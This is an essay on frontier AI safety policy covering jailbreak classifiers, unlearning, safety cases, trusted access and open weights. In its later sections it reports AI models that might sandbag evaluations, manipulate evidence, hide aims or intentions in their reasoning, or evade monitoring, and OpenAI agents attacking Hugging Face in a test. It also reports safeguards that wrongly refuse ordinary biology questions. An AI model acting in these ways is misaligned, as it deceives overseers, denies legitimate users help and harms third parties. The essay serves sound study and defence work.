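Anthropic could have prevented the gap on its contractor platforms with ordinary engineering, because it already had working guards and only needed to run them everywhere. A research precondition is harder to satisfy, because release has to wait for a result that nobody has yet. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained both kinds of requirement. It required keeping an ASL-3 model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, an engineering task whose cost and completion date a manager could have estimated. It also required a product that world-class experts could not jailbreak. This was a research problem because no company knew how to do it, and doubling the budget might not have produced a solution any sooner.

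Anthropic said it would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a long delay under its 2023 promise to pause. Its partners would keep their access to existing models during the delay.

It is also hard to tell when a developer has met a research precondition. An inspector can compare a logging system with its specification, but researchers who produce a new result often have to invent the test for it, and they may be tempted to choose one they can pass. A condition such as "sufficient progress" in some field is weak because the developer can declare it met at any time and a critic can keep denying it. It is better to specify an experiment that could fail. Red-teaming is such an experiment for jailbreaks. For methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model, the experiment is an attempt to restore that knowledge, and the result depends on how much effort the attacker can put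 in. There is no accepted experiment for showing that a model will not cause a catastrophe on its own.

### Training guards from written rules

Anthropic's main defense against universal jailbreaks was a pair of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues called them Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. (Claude's Constitution is a separate document about how Anthropic wants the model itself to behave.) For chemical weapons, the rules block help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. The rules about permitted content matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden material might block the whole subject.

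Sharma and colleagues built the guards in five steps:

1. They had a helpful-only model write questions across both lists, with harmful and harmless answers, and had another model remove any accidental refusals.
2. They multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. They had a helpful-only model invent further attacks.
4. They added a large pool of harmless material, which they collected from contractors instead of from customers' conversations.
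5. They trained language models on all of this, one to read requests and one to read answers.

The task is harder for the guard that reads answers, because its training data labels complete answers as harmful or harmless, but it has to judge each answer while it is still being written. After every token, which is a word or part of one, the guard estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. The first time an estimate passes a limit, the system stops the answer permanently, though it cannot take back what the user has already read.

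Sharma and colleagues wanted the training to reflect this, but training only on the highest estimate so far can be unstable. They used a mixture:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the guard's estimate after t tokens, and p_t is the value that training compares with the correct label. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the guard learns from every token at first and from the most suspicious point so far by the end.

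The input guard alone cut the success rate of the human red-teamers' requests from 14% to 2%. Adding the output guard reduced it to 0.5%.

The practical version for chemical weapons increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals is an average over all conversations, and the effect on chemistry questions was more noticeable. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to their original, broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Larger guards and more training data both blocked more attacks, so a developer could get more protection by using more computing for every conversation.

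The method turned part of the research problem into an engineering problem, because a developer can cover a new threat by writing new rules and generating new training data, without first inventing a new kind of safeguard.

### The same protection for less computing

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had cut the computing needed for guard models to a small fraction of its earlier level. Their first version used a single guard model that checks the answer together with the request. This is harder to get past than two guard models that each check only one of them, but it needed 50% more computing than the older pair.

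Checking in two stages offset the extra computing. A small guard model checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about a tenth of the total, to a larger one. The small model never blocks requests itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying customers. With other efficiency improvements, this system needed 28% of the computing that the older pair of guards used.

Linear probes reduced computation the most. While a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. This adds little computation because the main model has already produced the numbers. For one open model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token,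 roughly 21,000 times fewer than the approximately 8 billion needed by a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

Some harmful conversations begin innocently. If training penalized a probe for giving those openings low scores, it would learn to flag harmless openings too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

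The probe was almost as good as the larger separate guard at stopping a set of known jailbreaks. The two also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate guards. In the production version, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate guard, and the system weighs the two scores almost equally. This takes 3.5% as much computing as the older pair. If the older pair added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues' practical version did, the new system adds less than 1%. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a drawback for the people most likely to make them.

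Resistance to universal jailbreaks is the clearest case of a research precondition that a company has largely met. In 2023 no company could offer a product that resisted them, and by 2026 Anthropic could do so at low cost and with few wrong refusals. But the original condition required that world-class experts fail to break the defense, and experts with automated tools defeated the two-stage version. The research has made universal jailbreaks rare and laborious to find, which is enough to stop most novices but may not stop a well-funded team.

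### Repairing a guard that has failed

Since no safeguard is perfect, a developer also has to fix weaknesses faster than attackers can use them. In 2023, Anthropic sensibly suggested fixing a dangerous weakness in, for example, half the time it would realistically take to cause catastrophic harm. The developer would then have 30 days if an attacker needs 60 days of help, or 12 hours if a cyberattack takes one day.

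*Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether a developer could make such repairs after seeing only a few examples of a jailbreak. A language model writes many variations of each example, and the developer trains the guard to block them. The variations were important because a guard that learns from one example may recognise only that wording. This method substantially reduced the success of both the kinds of attack in the examples and attacks that differed from them, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests.

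In Anthropic's own test of the idea, later attacks succeeded far less often, but wrong refusals on advanced biology questions rose by 3.6 points, to 21.5%. One such increase is worth accepting for that protection, but if each of five repairs added as much, the guard would wrongly refuse more than a third of those questions. The increases may not add up this way, since each round of training can include new harmless examples, but a developer should report wrong refusals after every repair.

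The developer also has to detect a jailbreak before it can respond. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic expected to learn of new jailbreaks from its slower monitoring and its bounty programme. If it could not retrain the guards immediately, it would change the model's instructions to reinforce the restrictions. These measures do not help against a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private and the monitoring misses.

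### Taking the knowledge out of the model

A guard works outside the model, so it offers no protection once somebody has a copy of the weights. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that red-teaming might be difficult or impossible to pass if a developer released the weights or let customers retrain the model without supervision. To survive retraining, a safeguard would have to limit what the model knows. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data (data filtering) or try to remove the knowledge afterwards (unlearning).

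The test for either method is to retrain the model on the missing subject and see how quickly the ability returns. This is a reasonable research condition, provided the developer states the attack budget, meaning the amount of retraining the safeguard must withstand.

Early unlearning methods did badly on this test because they tended to suppress knowledge without removing it. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood thousands of steps of retraining in models of about 8 billion parameters. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat it. An attacker can change the settings until something works, so surviving one fixed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard is secure.

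Data filtering has done better. In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They attacked the models by retraining them on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted these attacks, outperforming existing unlearning and similar methods by more than a factor of ten, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

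O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. Their attack used roughly 0.05% as many, though this was still large by the standards of earlier experiments. The 1% allowance for extra training in Anthropic's 2023 policy would be about 5.5 billion tokens for these models, 18 times what the researchers tried. However, a determined attacker might find it hard to collect that much relevant text.

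Filtering also depends on recognising the dangerous text. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2025, filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. That reduction is useful but falls far short of removing all the model's knowledge of these subjects.

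Other researchers have tried to make removal more thorough without perfect filters. Lee and colleagues first used unlearning to suppress an ability, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. In small-scale tests in 2025, the copy resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80% as much computing power to produce. Later that year, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters so that its knowledge of biology collected in one part, which they then deleted. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as after a standard unlearning method. This approach tolerates some mistakes in labelling the data, which matters because nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand. But a model that small knows very little biology, and the result may not carry over to a model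 thousands of times larger.

The most serious limitation of filtering training data is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in a request, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found with their filtered models. A search tool might supply such information, and most products now include one. Filtering therefore helps most when dangerous information is hard to find, and less when it is public but difficult to understand. It would probably do little to prevent cyberattacks, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws already has most of the ability an attacker wants.

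So this precondition is only partly met. Timing is also a problem. A developer can add a guard to a finished model in days, but has to choose the data filter before training begins. If tests later show that the filter missed something, the developer has to rely on unlearning or retrain the model.

### An affirmative case for the model itself

Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4, the level above the one that introduced expert red-teaming, would have required progress in three research fields: interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations; alignment training, which means training a model to have the aims its developers intend; and model evaluation. Anthropic would have needed enough progress to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe on their own. It called the sketch an early guess that would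 probably change.

Safeguards against misuse increasingly depend on whether models can be trusted, even though a person who asks for help with a weapon is dangerous whether or not the model has aims of its own. Models write the training examples for the guards, which are themselves models. Anthropic relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractor conversations for misuse. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If one of these models deliberately overlooked dangerous requests, the developer's evidence about its safeguards would be wrong.

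Capability evaluations have the same weakness, because a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic's 2026 policy applies this concern to the whole risk assessment. It recommends that once AI systems do much of the underlying research and analysis, developers consider the possibility that those systems have manipulated key evidence.

A model that acts through software can do some of the things a human attacker would request, even when nobody requests them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, a safeguard that screened customers' requests for malicious ones would not have helped, because no customer had made a malicious request.

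In November 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of arguments that a developer might use for a hypothetical ASL-4 model. One used interpretability to show that the model was not reasoning deceptively. Another relied on control, which means showing that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it were hostile. The third examined training incentives to argue that nothing had rewarded the model for acquiring dangerous aims. All three arguments depended on research that nobody had finished.

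The control argument is the easiest to test, because a red team can instruct a model to get past the monitoring and see whether it succeeds. It resembles the argument for classifier guards. The other two arguments depend on what a model would do if nobody instructed it, and a test that finds nothing wrong may have missed the problem.

Researchers have made some progress on this by planting problems in models and then looking for them. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The experiment shows that an audit can uncover a hidden aim, and that access makes a large difference.

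A clean audit is weaker evidence of safety if aims that arise by accident are harder to find than planted ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer sees a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous aim, and that its audit finds three-quarters of planted aims and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 2.7% if the audit finds accidental aims just as often, but only to 7.7% if it finds a quarter of them. The developer can measure how often the audit finds planted aims, but has no comparable measurement for accidental ones.

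By early 2026, Anthropic's binding policy required a version of the affirmative case for any model that crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong aims and explain how the company had reduced them. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had already promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

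This was a reasonable precaution, and it gave outsiders an argument to examine. But a report on one model's risk of sabotage falls short of what the 2023 sketch described, which no developer seems to have produced. Anthropic argues, based on its alignment assessments and monitoring, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low but not negligible. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while training and testing models. It depends heavily on containment at that stage and trains frontier models without live internet access.

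### Goals that Anthropic grades in public

Two weeks after the verdict on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its policy and stopped making its own progress conditional on this kind of research. Instead, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly. It must discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports, and says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it.

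The table compares the main goals in Anthropic's roadmap as of spring 2026 with the progress Anthropic had reported by late October.

| Goal | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms all the bounty hunters together | 1 January 2027 | Declared complete on 19 October 2026 |
| Checks that Claude's training and behaviour match its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October 2026 |
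| Experimental projects in extreme security | 15 May 2026 for the first phase, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July 2026 |
| AI systems that investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development that AI systems search for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
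| A long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new goals added in October |

The red-teaming goal is the most relevant to misuse. Anthropic reported that it built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

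Comparing the system with the best submission on each question fairly represents the bounty hunters' collective ability, and is a harder test than comparing it with a typical submission. But Anthropic designed, ran and judged the comparison itself, and had not yet published the fuller account it promised. It also did not say in its announcement whether the system had advantages that outsiders lack, such as unlimited attempts without being banned.

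Meeting this goal would be a good sign about the testing, but it would not show that the safeguards are strong. If an automated system can beat every human submission within two days, an attacker with a similar system might do the same. Anthropic can use what it finds to repair the safeguards first, which may well give it the advantage. But the 2023 condition depended on whether the attack failed, while the 2026 goal depends only on whether Anthropic has become better at attacking, so a developer could meet the new goal with results that fail the old condition.

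The retired goal covered part of the research behind the affirmative case. Anthropic had planned to check its training data systematically against Claude's Constitution, use interpretability in its alignment assessments, and test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of the assessments. It had also used misaligned models to test its arguments, though less extensively than planned. It had stopped routinely checking the training data because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed; a later check also found nothing.

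It can be sensible to stop a check that finds nothing, but its method may be flawed, and Anthropic could have tested for this by planting faulty examples in the data. Anthropic said it was retiring the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective, and that it would publish more about its thinking. For the moment, its only remaining promise under this heading was to keep the public Constitution up to date. But the roadmap still listed consistent alignment audits among the things Anthropic expected to have in place by the time its models could automate top-level research, possibly as soon as early 2027.

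### OpenAI's conditions on training

OpenAI moved in the other direction in 2026, towards requiring evidence before it continues its own work. It already required safeguards before releasing a model that reached its High threshold. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed deliberate underperformance on tests and the ability to undermine safeguards separately, as research subjects, because OpenAI was still developing ways to measure them. The High and Critical thresholds therefore did not cover the dangers that most needed new research.

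In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it tried smaller runs, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment", Help Net Security reported. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful results.) This was a real research condition, since the run was stopped until the company had learned more. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. It had not published a standard for how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the research had succeeded or the company had decided it had waited long enough.

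A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making the requirement general, so that developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

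The guidelines detail what such a document should cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks and track whether it recognises tests, with set thresholds for stopping training. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions there. Developers should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack the systems that contain it, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

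According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and each could veto the run. The executives responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The veto gives the condition some force, though everyone who holds one works for the company.

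Meeting these guidelines does not show that a model is safe to release. As The Indian Express notes, they cover only reinforcement learning and exclude the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They also address only misbehaviour by the model itself, so a developer could meet all of them and still sell a model that gives dangerous help to a skilled attacker. By November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases, requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

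### A goal is not a condition

The obvious objection to Anthropic's change is that missing a goal doesn't stop a release, as missing a condition would. A company that falls behind on a safety goal can report this on a web page and keep selling its models. The people who set the goal can also postpone or drop it. Anthropic postponed one goal and retired another within eight months of the first roadmap.

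Anthropic replies that goals still put pressure on the company. Safety work often needs several departments to cooperate and sometimes to give up commercial priorities, and a public date makes it easier to get them to do so. Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On this view, a research condition that binds only one company might delay its models without making the world safer.

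Goals have some merit if the question is only whether research gets done. The red-teaming goal had a date and a comparison that could have gone badly, and Anthropic finished it early. "Sufficient progress" in interpretability had neither. A company that has to meet a vague condition before it can earn money has a strong reason to interpret it generously, or to conclude that its model has not reached the level at which the condition applies. A goal creates less of this pressure because the company can release its model whether or not it meets the goal.

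A goal cannot replace a condition when the research fails. A precondition is meant to establish what happens if nobody finds the answer, and the roadmap leaves that open. The difference matters most for alignment, where success is uncertain and hard to recognise, and where the roadmap no longer has a dated goal. It would have mattered little for jailbreaks, where the research succeeded.

A developer could combine the two by attaching a consequence to a measurable goal. For example, it could promise not to release a new model publicly until its best automated red team had attacked the guards for a stated number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic now has the attacking system and the test questions, so it could check this condition without a further breakthrough, though the condition might be very hard to meet.

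Anthropic's policy keeps one condition of the older kind. The company will delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until the company has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under its own recommendations, that argument would have to show that the model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

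## Release to some users, by other routes, or as open weights

A company that promises to delay a release has to define "release". The word usually means giving the public access to a model, but by then the model may already be working for the company's staff, running in another company's data centre, or answering vetted customers with some safeguards off. All of these are deployments, in the sense that somebody can get outputs from the model, and each gives an attacker different opportunities.

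| Route | How it differs | What a test has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | People type requests into the developer's own product, with every guard running | Whether skilled attackers can get dangerous help |
| Programming interface (API) | Customers connect their own software and can send thousands of requests automatically | Whether automated attacks succeed |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers train the model further on their own data | Whether that training removes refusals or adds dangerous abilities |
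| A partner's cloud | Another company runs the model, perhaps with different monitoring | Whether the guards and records work there too |
| Use inside the company | Staff and automated agents use early versions, often with fewer guards | Whether an insider, or the model itself, could cause harm |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get a version with some guards off | Whether the wrong person could get in, and how soon the developer would notice |
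| Published weights | Anyone can run and change a copy | What the model can do after determined retraining |

Anthropic's 2023 policy required each release route to pass red-teaming separately. If the company offered a fine-tuning service, for example, the red team had to use it as a customer could and still find "no practically important catastrophic misuse". Under the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also planned to scan its own staff's use of the model for misuse, keep records even of outputs it used for training, and require its distribution partners by contract to use the same or similar safety measures.

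Testing each release route separately matters because attackers choose which one to use. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time through the chat product and 40% of the time through a fine-tuning service that only 1% of customers use. Averaged over customers, the success rate is about 2.4%, but an attacker who knows about the fine-tuning service will use it and succeed 40% of the time.

By May 2025, Anthropic had replaced this rule with a review. Its Responsible Scaling Officer would reconsider the whole argument for the safeguards before the company put a model in a new kind of product or offered a new form of access, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic also said it tested its safeguards for consistency across products. A review of new products would probably not have caught the gap on its contractor platforms, because the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk.

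OpenAI treated internal use of Astra as a separate step. It says the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and that it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored everything the model did, including its reasoning. The evaluation concerns what the model might do unprompted, so OpenAI would have to rely on the monitoring to catch a member of staff who wanted to misuse it.

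GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) recommends that developers report whether their safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering a model, rather than once per model.

### One model with several sets of safeguards

Trusted access means giving vetted users a less restricted version of a model. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it in limited cases, such as for researchers who need potentially harmful biology capabilities to study cancer. In June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards off.

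Fable 5's guards look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they find one, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At first, it affected most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, but was no longer certain this was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work.

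Bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. By the calculation used earlier for the 2025 prototype, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 30 universal jailbreaks per 10,000 hours of similar attack. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief testing period. None of this testing bears on cyber misuse of Mythos 5, because the relevant safeguards are turned off in that version. The safety of Mythos 5 depends on who can use it and on what misuse Anthropic notices afterwards. Anthropic began requiring records of all use of both versions to be kept for 30 days, including use through other companies' platforms.

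Anthropic planned a third version, for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. This is a sensible way to divide access, since vaccine researchers have no more need for help with hacking than other users do.

OpenAI restricted Astra similarly. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws but does not create exploits. Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, received it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included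 the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations.

Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. OpenAI reports that the version for ordinary users refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, before any separate guard examined the requests.

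The effect of removing safeguards depends on which ones are removed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, as they stood in August for the models before Astra. Daybreak Blue removes the separate guards but keeps the model's trained refusals. Daybreak Red provides a model trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work better. OpenAI measured how often each version completed a set of advanced cyber requests.

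| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Red makes a very large difference to this kind of work, while Blue makes almost none. Blue may still help a great deal with routine defence, which the test did not cover. Because OpenAI had trained the Red model further, it ran a new capability evaluation and judged the model High but not Critical.

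In place of the missing safeguards, OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors what they do, limits them to approved uses and has them sign legal statements. From September 2026 it also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device without which a stolen password is useless. It encouraged but did not require customers to turn on automatic review of their agents' riskier actions. Organisations without their own specialists can instead hire a security company to use the models on their behalf, under safeguards that OpenAI says vary with the job.

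### What trusted access is for, and how it fails

The main argument for trusted access is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a computer, all in the core of one popular operating system. The model also found flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI reported them to Google.

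Biologists have also complained about overcautious safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5 blocked so many ordinary biology questions that Anthropic released an update in August, which cut wrongful blocks by about 85%. In September, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access. OpenAI has a programme for vetted developers of tools for pandemic preparedness. Exemptions like these may also help the public safeguards. Anthropic argued in 2025 that people with legitimate work have less reason to look for jailbreaks if they can apply for an exemption.

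Under its 2025 rules, Anthropic had to show that the controls on trusted users gave "equivalent levels of assurance" to the safeguards they replaced. Staff vetted each customer by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

It is hard to show that vetting and monitoring users protects as well as a guard that blocks dangerous answers. A guard can stop a dangerous answer whoever asks for it, while an identity check only makes it less likely that the person asking is dangerous. Monitoring may catch misuse, but often after the model has answered, which may be too late to stop a cyberattack. A developer could red-team the vetting by having people apply under false identities or try to take over an approved account. Anthropic's 2025 report and OpenAI's announcement describe the companies' controls but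 give no results from such tests.

Restricted access has already failed at least once. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission, partly through one member's access as an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of approved accounts. Suppose each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being taken over or misused in a year. The chance of this happening at least once is 2% with 20 accounts and 86% with 2,000. A developer that wants to reach thousands of hospitals, water companies and small software projects should therefore assume that some accounts will be taken over or misused, and plan to detect this quickly. The developer also has a commercial reason to approve applicants, because it gains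 from every customer it accepts. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

Outside review would help with this, but regulators have so far paid the subject little attention. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* observed that evaluations of biological risk had mostly covered the standard public product. It put evaluating trusted access first among five priorities for Europe. The others include monitoring and reporting incidents after release, and stating in advance which response each capability threshold triggers. Developers could adopt these now, though some of the paper's nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the EU's AI Office or a revised code of practice.

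Specialised biology models raise the same problem. Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model trained on genetic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Restricting only the largest general models therefore leaves part of the risk in place. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate and methods for checking.

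### Publishing the weights

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the company published the weights of these two open models, determined attackers could retrain them to stop refusing or to be better at causing harm, and OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on safeguards as it can with a hosted model. It has to show that the model would not be dangerous even after an attacker had improved it. The exception would be if the developer could rely on tamper-resistant training, but that remains unproven against a well-funded attacker.

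Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise developers of recent open models for estimating harm by how often the published model refuses unsafe requests. This is a little unfair to Meta, which in 2024 had also compared people working with and without its Llama 3 model. In the paper's own tests, the released gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but it outscored human experts after retraining.

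### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could before the company published it in August 2025. They first trained a version that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology, where it learned to use a web browser and practised on specialist material, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on hacking puzzles in a simulated environment.

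OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This is a more demanding test than Anthropic's 2023 rule, which allowed for extra training worth 1% of the original cost. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, 1% of which is $42,000. An attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could therefore afford the computing to train a comparable model, so the assumption that nobody would do so depends mainly on attackers lacking the expertise.

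They compared the retrained model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. They chose o3 because OpenAI had judged it to be below High in both subjects. They also compared the retrained model with leading open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which people could already download.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it was still worse at this than human experts. In SecureBio's separate tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models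 could do in biology, because at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the tests.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. gpt-oss therefore probably adds even less risk than the scores suggest. On one new test of laboratory troubleshooting, though, gpt-oss clearly beat all the open rivals even before retraining.

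The margin below High is less reassuring. Only a month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and said its previous models were close to the threshold. A model that performs about as well as o3 is therefore not far below it. If somebody later found a better way to bring out a hosted model's abilities, OpenAI could add safeguards. But attackers will still have access to the gpt-oss weights in 2027 or 2030, and could train them with newer methods than were available for testing in 2025.

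Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data and o4-mini was trained on the full amount. Halving the material is much milder than removing it, so this is weak evidence against more thorough filtering. But it does show that developers should measure a filter's effect before counting it as a safeguard.

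This kind of test gives a developer a clear reason to publish a model well behind the most capable ones, but supporters of openness need a different argument for publishing a model that reaches the threshold.

### Can society's other defences take the place of safeguards?

One argument is that dangerous abilities will spread whatever any one company does, so society should strengthen the defences that an attacker still faces after getting help from a model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Against a biological attack, these defences include checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines. They work just as well against an attacker who used another company's model or none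 at all.

Openness also has benefits that trusted access cannot easily match. OpenAI points out that open models may be especially useful for health care where privacy or cost rules out a hosted product. Users of open models don't have to persuade a company that they are legitimate, and they can't suddenly lose access, as customers did when Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The usual reply is that an attacker can use a published model the same day, while a new vaccine or a national screening system may take years. The heads of several leading AI companies have asked the US government to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, Hindustan Times reports, but no such law had passed by the autumn of 2026. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that for some highly capable models, the risks of open release could outweigh the benefits, partly because a developer cannot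 undo the release.

In the earlier example, safeguards reduced the expected deaths a model added each year from 2,000 to 100. If the developer published the weights instead, screening, detection and treatment would have to make attacks twenty times less harmful to get the same result. That might be possible for some cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same open model to find flaws and software companies can release fixes within days, though many organisations install them late. It seems much less likely for a disease that spreads between people.

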